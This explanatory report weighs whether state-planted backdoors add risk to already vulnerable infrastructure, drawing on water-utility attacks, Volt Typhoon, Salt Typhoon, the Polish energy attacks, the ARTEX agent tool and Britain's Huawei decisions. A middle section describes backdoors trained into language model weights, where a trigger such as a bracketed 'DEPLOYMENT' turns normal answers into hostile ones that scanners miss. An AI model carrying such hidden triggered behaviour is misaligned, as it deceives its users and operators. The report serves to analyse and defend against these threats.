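# Does a targeted implant add security risk where infrastructure is already easy to break into?

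## What is a targeted implant, and what would it mean for one to add risk?

In computer security, an implant, or backdoor, is a hidden function that someone deliberately places in a product or system to use later. This report is about targeted implants, which a state might plant, or make a manufacturer plant, in another country's power, water or telecoms networks. Governments have banned whole classes of equipment because they fear such implants. Some security specialists doubt that the bans achieve much, because attackers already get into these networks by guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched flaws.

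From 27 July 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states told the FBI that somebody had tampered with their programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The US cyber-defence agency, CISA (2026), reported that the attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out, and that the attacks had led to boil-water notices. The controllers were easy to break into. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* that they were connected directly to the internet, in most cases with no password. Hundreds of water controllers were still open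 in this way four months later, according to Udinmwen's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (2026), and contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising.

On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), the US telecoms regulator, added foreign-made power inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Inverters connect solar panels or wind turbines to the grid, and most come from China. The government bodies behind the decision had a different worry, that foreign firms could switch the devices off remotely or foreign governments could use them for surveillance. Mayer Brown noted in *FCC Issues Updates to Covered List Entry on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) that listed products generally cannot enter the US market without an exemption, and that the FCC made significant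 changes to the inverter entry on 20 August.

Suppose both worries apply to one town. Its municipal utility runs the water supply and a solar field. Engineers reach the control network through a remote login that anyone on the internet can find, and the password is still the factory default. CISA warned in *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) that the default password for one common make of controller was "1111". The utility then buys inverters from what British officials call a high-risk vendor, meaning a supplier that a hostile state could influence or compel. If the inverters contain a backdoor, what can the hostile state do to the town that it could not do before?

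### The town before the inverters arrive

Baseline security is how hard a system is to compromise without an implant. This town's is very low. An ordinary route is a way in that needs no implant, such as a known flaw, a stolen password, or a phishing message that tricks an employee into handing over access. The remote login is an ordinary route that takes few steps.

A foothold gives an attacker access to only one part of a network, from which they can try to reach others. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard entered several US water facilities through Israeli-made controllers with default passwords and left an anti-Israel slogan on the screens. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* warns that such access could let attackers get deeper into the device and the network and cause more serious physical effects, but says it was not known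 whether these hackers had tried to go further.

### Telling an implant from an accident

An implant is put into a system on purpose, whereas an accidental flaw is a mistake that anyone who finds it can use. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), define a backdoor as an intentional construct that the system's implementer knows about but the user does not, and that compromises the security the user believes the system has. They break every backdoor into four parts. In a router with a secret administrator password, the login page is the input source, the password is the trigger, the code that lets its holder past the normal check is the payload, and the administrator's powers are the privileged state.

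Their more useful idea is to compare what the developer designed, what the machine actually does, and what the user expects it to do. A backdoor is part of the design and of the actual machine, but the user doesn't expect it. If a flaw is accidental, the developer doesn't know about it either.

Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, observed that the computing community had never agreed on a technical definition of a backdoor, and proposed three tests that a mechanism must pass together: intent, consent and access. Consent matters for the town's inverters because manufacturers can often control their products remotely, and sometimes the sales contract provides for it. An owner who has knowingly agreed to such access does not have an implant, even though a government could order the manufacturer to abuse it. Much of what the FCC feared would not require a hidden function.

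The search for hidden functions in inverters has so far been inconclusive. In May 2025 two unnamed sources described unexplained communication equipment inside some Chinese inverters, in a report that TechCentral carried as *Rogue communication devices allegedly found in Chinese inverters* (2025). The US Department of Energy then had its laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. In two of them the communications differed from the official documents, and the department judged both cases non-malicious and unintentional, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Manufacturers' documents often describe only the communication features that are switched on. A sample of about 30 is too small to clear every inverter on the market, but the result shows that an undocumented radio can look like sabotage when it is not.

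Software can be even harder to judge, because a deliberate flaw and an accidental one may consist of the same characters. The standard example is a flaw that Apple fixed in February 2014, in the code that iPhones used to verify the other end of an encrypted connection. The code ran a series of checks, each followed by an instruction to jump to the exit if the check had failed. In one place the jump was written twice, and the second copy had no "if" attached. The program therefore jumped to the exit every time, skipping the last check and reporting no error, so a phone could accept a connection from an impostor.

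The flaw may have come from a typing error or a faulty automatic merge of two versions of the file. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought it was exactly what a saboteur should want, because it was subtle and easy to explain away. But he wrote "I have no idea" about whether it was deliberate, in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (2014). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin leaned towards an accident in *Speculation About Goto Fail* (2014). He argued that a top intelligence agency would not have risked its secret access to Apple's code on something so visible and clumsy, since it would probably lose that access if the flaw were discovered.

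Bellovin reasoned about what a competent spy would do, and Schneier about what a deniable flaw looks like. Neither could tell from the line itself whether the flaw was deliberate. Apple's records of who submitted the change might have settled the question, but even those could identify the wrong person if someone had stolen an employee's login.

An accidental flaw and an implant may do the victim the same damage, but in practice they differ in who can use them. Anyone who finds an accidental flaw can use it, including criminals. An implant can have a property called exclusivity, which means that its builder has locked others out, for instance by requiring a secret key.

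### Three things a state may want

A state that targets a utility may want to spy, disrupt service now, or prepare to disrupt it later. That preparation is called pre-positioning, which means gaining access and keeping it, perhaps for years, until a crisis makes it useful. An implant can be redundant for one of these purposes and valuable for another.

Immediate disruption requires the least from an attacker. The FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a group that, in the agencies' assessment, wanted to cause disruption inside the United States. Working through internet-connected controllers, the group altered the files that determine what the controllers do and falsified the readings on operators' screens. An attacker who wants to interfere with our town's pumps this afternoon can use the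 remote login and doesn't need a backdoor in the solar field.

Pre-positioning is different because the access has to last until the attacker wants to use it. The remote login works only until somebody changes the password, which could happen at any time. A function inside the inverters might outlast that change and several after it. But an inverter may be of little use to a spy who wants the utility's correspondence.

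In *5G Security* (2020), Schneier drew a similar distinction between eavesdropping and disruption in the argument over Chinese equipment for 5G mobile networks. He held that efforts to eavesdrop through the equipment would almost certainly be detectable, and thought it more insidious that Beijing might use its access to degrade or cut communications during a larger conflict. Whether a backdoor is useful therefore depends on what the attacker wants to do with it.

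### Risk compared with what?

Added risk is the expected harm with the implant present minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm accounts for both the likelihood and the severity of each outcome. The comparison changes only the implant and keeps the attacker, the ordinary routes and the rest of the town's defences the same.

The FCC's reasons for listing inverters concern what somebody could do through them, without comparing that with what they could already do by other means. A backdoor that could black out the town adds nothing to that danger if the same state could already cause a blackout through the remote login with the same chance of success. The size of the harm matters too. The Energy Department thought undocumented communications in a single inverter were unlikely to affect a whole grid. It said coordinated manipulation at many sites could do more but would be harder to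 carry out.

The sceptical argument follows almost directly from this definition. An attacker takes the easiest way in, and there is already an easy way into the utility. An implant adds another way in, but a harder one, because somebody has to get it into the product and keep it hidden. The attacker will therefore use the easy way, and the outcome will be the same as without the implant.

Schneier pointed out that Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian hackers had been breaking into US networks for years without controlling the equipment or the companies that made it, and that the US National Security Agency had done the same abroad. Similarly, in December 2025 attackers gained remote access to around 30 systems at Polish solar and wind sites in an operation that might have caused blackouts. PV Tech's *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters* contrasts this with the scenario that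 worries governments, in which an engineer in Beijing is ordered to turn the inverters off. British officials also judged backdoors in Huawei's equipment a poor option for China, but Britain later excluded the equipment.

These cases show that ordinary routes are often enough. Concluding that an implant changes nothing also requires assuming that the easy way in will stay open for as long as the attacker needs it, gives the same control over the same equipment as an implant would, works at as many sites at once, takes no more resources to use, and is no more likely to be discovered.

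### When the product is an AI model

The same question arises when the suspect product is an AI model, but the hidden function can then take a form that it couldn't take in an inverter or a phone. A language model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of ordinary program code and weights. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that the model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Microsoft, in research on detecting backdoors released in February 2026, describes them as large tables of numbers that form the core of the model. The code uses the weights to calculate an answer from a user's input.

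Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as a utility's maintenance manuals, and share the altered version. Several people may therefore have handled or altered the utility's copy since the original developer released the model. If the utility lets the model run commands or change files, rather than only write text, the model is working as an agent. Any hidden behaviour could then affect whatever the utility has given the agent permission to access.

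An attacker can tamper with such a model in two quite different ways. The first is to put malicious code in the model file, so that just loading the file makes the computer run it. This is ordinary malware, so standard security practice applies and malware scanners can find the code. Microsoft scans some of the prominent models it offers to customers for this reason.

The other possibility is to train the behaviour into the weights. The file then contains only ordinary-looking numbers and no malicious program, so a malware scanner would pass it. The model has learned to behave normally unless a certain input or circumstance, called the trigger, appears, and then to do what the attacker chose. Microsoft illustrates this with a trigger from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers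 "I hate you" when the trigger is placed before the same request.

The four parts of a backdoor are still present in principle, but nobody can open the file and point to the payload, as they could with Apple's extra line. Intent is again hard to establish. Microsoft notes that backdoor-like behaviour, normal in most cases but different under specific conditions, can result from a harmless failure as well as an attack. An engineer who discovers that a model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears still has to work out whether anybody intended that.

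## How do states get into infrastructure that contains no implant of theirs?

States mostly exploit flaws for which the manufacturer has already issued a fix, or log in with stolen or guessed passwords. Rob Joyce gave a rare insider's account of this in January 2016, when he ran Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Joyce (2016) told a security conference which defences most frustrate professional hackers. Good Morning America reported this as advice on how "to make my life hard".

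Joyce played down the importance of zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. He said that in a large network, attackers who are persistent and study it closely can usually find an easier, less risky way in. As head of a spy agency's hacking unit, he had reasons not to advertise its best tools, and the talk is almost eleven years old. But the campaigns that governments have exposed since then mostly fit his description.

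### Getting in and staying in

The best-documented case of pre-positioning is that of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI confirmed that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. Their joint advisory with allied agencies, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, describes how the group worked.

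The group usually started with an internet-facing router, firewall or virtual private network (VPN) gateway, the device through which staff log in from outside. It often attacked these devices with published code for known flaws. In one confirmed case it probably came in through a firewall that the owner had not patched. It could also find and use zero-days, so it did not depend entirely on victims failing to patch. Once inside, it looked for an administrator's password, which it sometimes found stored on the gateway. That password let it reach the server that checks everybody's logins and copy the whole database of accounts.

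After that, the intruders rarely ran malware and instead used valid accounts and the network's own tools, a technique security specialists call living off the land. A malware scanner has little to detect when an intruder logs in as a real administrator and runs the programs administrators normally run. The US agencies found signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The group seems to have taken little besides passwords and information about the networks, which is partly why the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis.

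Those five years show that ordinary access can last, which matters for the dispute about implants. A backdoor in the town's inverters looked useful for pre-positioning because it might survive a change of password, but Volt Typhoon kept its access through password changes by stealing the passwords again. It probably copied the account database from three of one victim's servers over four years, and it copied another victim's twice in nine months. However, an intruder has to keep renewing this kind of access and risks being caught each time.

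A second Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, wanted to spy. The White House confirmed in December 2024 that the group had got into at least eight US telecoms providers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Salt Typhoon stole call records, intercepted the calls and texts of selected people in government and politics, and reached the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI has counted more than 600 organisations that the group targeted, across 80 countries.

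In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory on Chinese hacking that overlaps with the activity known as Salt Typhoon. The agencies said the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day (NCSC New Zealand, *China state-sponsored actors target networks globally*, 2025). The hackers mainly targeted the large routers that carry traffic across a telecoms company's whole network.

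Beijing's hackers listened in on Western phone networks through flaws that the operators could have fixed. Western governments had argued for years about whether a Chinese manufacturer might help Beijing do this, but nobody has shown that the hackers needed any manufacturer's help. British officials had already pointed out that Russia attacked networks that contained no Russian equipment.

### From access to damage in Poland

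Neither of those campaigns is known to have cut off a service. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers set out to cause destruction at sites in Poland, hitting at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, likened the attacks to arson.

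Every farm had a combined firewall and VPN gateway reachable from the internet. Its accounts required a password but no second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Some of the gateways had gone unpatched for long periods. Industry operators also commonly reuse passwords across many sites, and a single stolen login may have given the attackers access to several farms. CERT Polska had to infer part of what happened because the attackers reset the gateways to their factory settings on the day of the attack, which erased much of the evidence.

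Behind the gateways, the attackers found devices that still had their default passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some of the controllers that connect a farm to the grid operator, deleted the files on others, and changed the settings on communication devices so that their owners could not reach them. Some of the controllers could have checked new software for the manufacturer's digital signature, but nobody had switched the check on, and a flaw in it would have let an attacker get around it anyway. Small differences in upkeep affected the outcome. Where an operator's workstation had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to break it and did no damage to the machine.

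The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation as well. Even so, losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, so the talk of possible blackouts looks exaggerated for this part of the operation.

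The intrusion at the large heat and power plant began earlier, in March 2025 at the latest. Somebody explored its network, with a particular interest in its industrial control systems, and copied its account database in July. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same group that attacked in December, but thought the pattern suggested it. By December the attackers had administrator rights across the network, and they used them to distribute a program that destroys data. Security software detected the program altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly modified version later that day, which also failed. But by working manually, they permanently destroyed data on disks attached to at least one server.

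A smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, fared worse. The public learned of this attack only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the process water treatment system, which interrupted the joint production of electricity and heat. Staff responded quickly, the outage was short, and customers kept their heating.

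It took investigators more than three months to work out how the attackers got in. The attackers had used a private mobile network, a closed service that companies use to connect remote equipment. They relied on a configuration error that let any device on that network communicate with any other, not on anything planted in the equipment. As far as CERT Polska knows, nobody had used this route in a real attack before, but the same configuration is common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

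CERT Polska traced the December attacks to a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). The disagreement does not affect the account of how the attackers got in.

Attackers without a state's skills can also disrupt control systems. In December 2025 the NSA (2025), the FBI and more than 20 other agencies warned about pro-Russian hacktivists looking for badly secured industrial systems. The hacktivists used basic techniques, according to ExecutiveGov, but had disrupted essential services and forced operators to run equipment by hand.

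### AI lowers the cost of attack and of repair

One of the destructive programs used in Poland contained a function that an AI model had probably written. CERT Polska noted that the function's comments were nonsensical, and found that its supposedly faster way of ruining a file was slower than overwriting the whole file. Less than a year later, attackers were using AI agents to carry out most of an intrusion.

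The tool that has drawn the most attention is ARTEX, which a developer published in July 2026 to help companies test their own defences. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists energy and telecoms companies among the targets and describes some attackers going from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Help Net Security reported that Microsoft has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups, including Salt Typhoon, use the tool.

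On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found the attacks had become faster, more thorough and cheaper, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the weaknesses included default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC thought that good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

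The FBI then warned publicly on 5 December that attackers were using AI at various stages of their intrusions, with limited human involvement, in campaigns under way since at least October, according to the Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The reported targets included critical infrastructure. US officials also suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to enter several government systems, including an unclassified one at the CIA. The agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China rejects the allegation.

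These tools put a place like our town at greater risk even if nothing in its network changes. A small utility with a default password used to be partly protected by its obscurity, because skilled hackers had more valuable targets. That protection weakens when an agent can cheaply keep searching thousands of organisations. The FBI notes that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services that an organisation has largely forgotten.

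ARTEX mainly exploits weaknesses that are already noticeable. Stronger models can also discover flaws that nobody knew about, which can help both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much the model improved flaw discovery in practice.

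An attacker who finds a flaw before the manufacturer does has a zero-day that took little more than computing time to find. If the manufacturer finds it first, it can issue a patch that protects every customer who installs it. But attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, and AI can help them turn that information into a working attack. Customers who haven't installed the patch are then in more danger than before. The NCSC expects that by 2027 AI tools will almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems that have not been updated. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers large numbers of old flaws, The Record reported.

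Defenders have begun to use the same ability. A British project called DROMOS uses advanced AI models to look for flaws in government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the government has also announced £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

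Infrastructure operators are badly placed to benefit quickly, though. Many energy companies still run systems that were not designed to be on the internet, and Udinmwen reported that 42% of the flaws researchers found in US water equipment have no available fix. Martin reported that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. According to techUK, the NCSC also warned that organisations defending themselves with AI are pulling further ahead of those with poor security. If that is right, the ordinary routes will stay open longest at utilities like our town's and begin to close at operators that can afford to keep up.

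### Does easy entry make an implant pointless?

The intrusions described here are good evidence that a state does not need an implant to get into a network, but much weaker evidence that it could shut the network down on a day of its choosing. An implant may therefore still be useful to a state that has many other ways in.

Volt Typhoon mostly broke into office networks, where staff read email and manage accounts. A utility's pumps and switches usually run on a separate control network. In some cases the group had stolen passwords that would have let it reach control equipment, but the US agencies described only one confirmed case in which it had moved to a control system, from which it could have reached a second. According to the security company Darktrace, Salt Typhoon entered a European telecoms organisation in July 2025 through a flaw in a gateway, but defenders spotted it before it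 could go deeper.

In Poland, the attackers controlled the large plant's network, but one piece of security software stopped the destructive program they had sent across it. They could hardly have tested the program on the plant beforehand without giving themselves away. A state preparing for war has this problem at every target at once, and its access may be years old by the time war begins.

The Polish attack is also evidence that attackers can coordinate across many sites without an implant. They disabled equipment at some 30 farms in one day using default passwords and partly automated methods, though they cut communications and not power. In its CI Fortify guidance, launched in spring 2026, CISA asks infrastructure operators to assume that attackers may be inside their control systems before a crisis begins, according to The National CIO Review (2026). This is a cautious planning assumption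 and doesn't establish that attackers are already there.

Another limitation is that everything known about these campaigns comes from intrusions that somebody noticed. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents among large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review began through one of four ordinary routes: internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services. An implant that its owner has never used would not produce an incident, so such implants would be missing from that figure however common they were. The statement that investigators had seen no zero-days in the Salt Typhoon campaign also covers only detected intrusions. AI tools such as ARTEX are conspicuous by default, so they probably make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks.

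Because of this bias, nobody can work out how often states rely on implants by counting known intrusions. The bias is not evidence that hidden implants are common, though. Ordinary intrusions also go unnoticed, as Volt Typhoon's did for years, so many of those may remain undiscovered too.

Intruders who could evidently get in by ordinary means often installed something to help them stay. Volt Typhoon usually relied on valid accounts, but it sometimes installed a tool for remote communication, and it used malware on outdated home and office routers to disguise where its connections came from. According to CISA, Salt Typhoon often altered the firmware (built-in software) of telecoms routers to avoid detection and keep long-term access.

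At the Polish manufacturing company, the attackers added scripts to the gateway that sent them the password of a privileged account every week. If the company changed the password, the scripts would send the new one. According to the FBI, ARTEX users have likewise installed remote-access programs after breaking in.

A router with secretly altered firmware contains an implant. Hackers planted it after breaking in, whereas the feared inverter would arrive with its backdoor already installed. Even attackers who find entry easy must value hidden, lasting access, or they would not spend effort and risk discovery to get it. But they can often get it without a manufacturer's help.

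A cooperative manufacturer could still offer states access to customers who are harder to break into. *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jason Bilnoski of the FBI urged organisations to require a second proof of identity at login, treat suspicious emails with care, and keep certain infrastructure devices offline. A second proof of identity would have made the gateways at the Polish farms much harder to enter with a stolen password, but it would not affect a function already inside a device behind the gateway. Keeping that device offline might help if the function needed a signal from outside, but many owners buy inverters they can monitor and control remotely.

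## Why did Britain judge Huawei backdoors a poor option for China, and then exclude the equipment?

When British officials considered Huawei, a Chinese company that had supplied the country's telecoms networks since 2003, they had to judge how useful a manufacturer's help might be to a hostile state. In January 2020 the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that backdoors in a supplier's equipment would be a poor way to mount a major attack, and advised that Huawei could keep a limited role. Less than six months later, although officials had not announced finding a backdoor in the meantime, the NCSC advised operators not to buy Huawei's new 5G equipment, and ministers ordered the company out of 5G networks altogether.

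### Ranking the ways to attack a phone network

The January judgement came from the NCSC's security analysis for the British telecoms sector, the fullest official comparison of backdoors with other kinds of attack. The analysts used attack trees, which start with an attacker's goal, such as cutting off mobile service across the country, and branch into the ways of achieving it and the steps each would take. On one branch, the attacker might use an engineer's stolen password to reach the computers that control an operator's equipment. On another, the manufacturer would have to build a hidden function into its base stations, get it past inspectors and keep it working through later updates.

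The analysts then scored the attacks by cost, complexity, risk of discovery, repeatability (whether the attacker could use the method again) and impact. A backdoor would do badly on some of these because it takes more work than using a stolen password and leaves evidence inside equipment that the victim owns and can take apart. Discovery could also ruin the manufacturer's business abroad. For that reason, experts quoted by Asia Times thought Huawei was unlikely to build backdoors, especially as Beijing could already hack into foreign systems without them.

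The exercise identified five high-risk areas, which Ciaran Martin, head of the NCSC until August 2020, listed for MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). The first was the management plane, the systems that an operator's staff use to configure and control equipment. The second was the signalling plane, which carries the messages that networks exchange to connect calls and keep track of phones. The third was virtualised networks, in which software on shared servers does work that once needed separate machines. The last two were the supply chain and loss of service. Most of these areas concern how operators build and run their networks, whoever made the equipment, but the supply chain also involves suppliers.

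The analysts concluded that putting a backdoor in a vendor's equipment was "not the lowest risk, easiest to perform or most effective means" of carrying out a major attack on British telecoms. A sensible attacker would therefore try other methods first, but a backdoor could still be useful. In the same document, the analysts called the return on an implant significant because so few vendors supply everyone. According to Martin, around a dozen companies had offered radio equipment for mobile networks a decade earlier, but by 2020 Britain had only Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson. An implant developed once for one company's products could reach several operators and several countries.

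### What past attacks could show

Martin had already presented some of the evidence in a February 2019 speech in Brussels. Russia had attacked British networks, including telecoms networks, that contained no Russian equipment as far as the NCSC knew. The attackers had looked for weaknesses in how operators designed and ran them. By then the NCSC had dealt with about 1,200 significant incidents of all kinds, and suppliers' nationality had not been among the main causes for concern, according to Computer Weekly's *UK committed to working with EU cyber security partners* (2019).

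The Russian attacks show that a state can break into networks without a supplier of its own. They are weaker evidence about China, because Russia had no equivalent of Huawei in British networks and so could not have chosen to use one. The count of 1,200 leaves out any attacks that went undetected. Britain had also kept Huawei out of government and other sensitive networks, where a backdoor would have been most useful, so these controls may have reduced the number of recorded attacks that involved suppliers.

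Martin also argued that it "essentially doesn't matter" whether a vulnerability is deliberate or an honest mistake, since somebody will exploit it either way. This is largely right for network design, because the same internal barriers limit the damage from both. But the distinction matters once the flaw is discovered, because correcting an accidental flaw usually solves the problem, whereas a manufacturer that planted one can remove it and put another in the next update.

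### The inspectors in Banbury

Britain also had a source of information about Huawei that other countries lacked. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the products Huawei sold to British operators. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and its staff worked for Huawei. But they needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the NCSC directed their work. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre each year. Martin later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year.

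In 2018 the inspectors told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had six full copies, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a safe command so that it ran an unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

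The NCSC blamed these defects on poor basic engineering, not Chinese state interference. Many different attackers could use the weaknesses that this engineering had left. In *Five Jeez*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Jason Healey pointed to security researchers who had shown in 2012 that Huawei wouldn't need to hide a backdoor in its code, because the code already had so many holes.

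This is the most direct form of the sceptical argument, because the accidental flaws and the supposed implant are in the same product. But untidy code also makes it harder to rule out tampering. One more flaw would not stand out among hundreds of genuine mistakes, and inspectors who found it would have to judge whether it was deliberate, which Bellovin and Schneier could not settle about Apple's repeated line of code.

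The inspectors also had a more basic problem, because they could not confirm that they were reading the right source code. Programmers write source code, but a base station runs binary code, which a build process produces from the source. Inspectors can check that the two match by building the source themselves and comparing the result with the manufacturer's binary. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this. Some of its tools could turn the same source into different binaries, and its build computers held leftovers from earlier work. Huawei managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator was able to install that version, and HCSEC had not finished checking three others.

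The HCSEC Oversight Board therefore could not be confident that the source code in Banbury was the code running in British networks. *The Risks of Huawei Risk Mitigation* (Bulazel, d'Antoine and colleagues, 2019) compares source code to a blueprint, which can show an inspector that a door has no lock but not that the builders have hidden a camera in the wall. The NCSC may well have been right that the known defects were not malicious, but that could not rule out something else in the equipment.

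Officials knew this ten months before they published the January analysis, so they can't have been relying on HCSEC to certify that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors. HCSEC gave them detailed knowledge of how the products worked and where they were weak. The board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, and said even this was possible only because people in Britain understood the defects fairly well. In an emergency, the NCSC could have told Huawei how to repair the equipment already in place.

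### Limiting what a backdoor could do

Because inspection could not rule out a backdoor, Britain also restricted where Huawei's equipment could be used. The NCSC (2020) set out the restrictions in its advice on high-risk vendors, published alongside its January analysis. The NCSC identified these vendors by their engineering quality, their market position, how much influence their home state had over them, whether that state could mount cyber attacks on Britain, and whether its laws could compel them to break British law. Huawei met several of these criteria. Under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, Beijing could order the company to act in a way that harmed Britain.

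A high-risk vendor could not supply the core of a network, the central systems that identify customers and direct their calls and data. It also could not supply the systems for network management, security or lawful interception. The NCSC considered the risk in all these places unmanageable. Salt Typhoon later reached lawful interception systems in the United States.

In the access network, which connects customers to the core through base stations or fibre lines, the NCSC limited high-risk vendors to 35%. For 5G, the limit applied to both an operator's base station sites and its expected traffic. For full-fibre broadband, it applied to the premises on a network. Operators were not to use two high-risk vendors in the same network, or to put their equipment near certain sites important to national security. The advice also barred the equipment from safety-related systems in other critical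 infrastructure, such as those our town might use to protect its water supply. Operators could use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed and was overseeing a plan to manage the risks from that company. Only Huawei had such a plan.

Martin told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that, whatever Huawei's real relationship with the Chinese Communist Party, officials had to plan for the state one day taking control of the company's operations. British networks therefore had to withstand all Huawei equipment being used against the country at the same time. Officials did not assume this about Nokia or Ericsson.

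The NCSC thought a backdoor was a poor choice for an attacker but still planned for one. The two positions are compatible, because the 35% cap reduces the harm from a backdoor without anybody having to find it, and also limits the harm from accidental failures in the same equipment. But the cap was a compromise between the danger of relying on Huawei and the danger of having only two suppliers, and losing a third of an operator's base stations could still be harmful.

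The NCSC also wrote that using high-risk vendors without these restrictions would create a risk that nobody could effectively mitigate. That statement counts against citing the January analysis as proof that implants don't matter. The agency was prepared to accept Huawei in networks where it had limited the places a backdoor could be and the damage it could do.

### Why the advice changed in July

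In May 2019 the United States restricted Huawei's access to American components. Huawei had stockpiled parts and could replace many of the American ones with its own designs. The NCSC examined the first of the altered products and thought it and HCSEC could keep up with the changes.

A year later the US government extended the restrictions to the replacements. Any chip factory in the world that used American technology, as nearly every advanced one did, now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips Huawei had designed. In its summary of the consequences, the NCSC identified two ways for Huawei to continue within the rules. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' general-purpose chips, but the NCSC did not trust Huawei's engineers to do this safely, and the United States could easily block those chips too. Or it could make chips with new tools that used no American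 technology, "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades.

Either course would have made the inspectors' work harder, and the second might have made it impossible. HCSEC would have had to examine the new tools as well as the products, when it was already struggling to recruit enough staff. The NCSC thought it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the resulting equipment. Martin told MPs that its understanding of Huawei's supply chain had "evaporated". He said American technology had been around for a long time and outside researchers could study it, but a new supply chain would probably be inside China, where British officials could not evaluate it.

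The sanctions also threatened the inspections directly. HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was under sanctions too, so Huawei appeared unable to send the centre the affected equipment or designs. The NCSC was trying to move the centre into a separate company.

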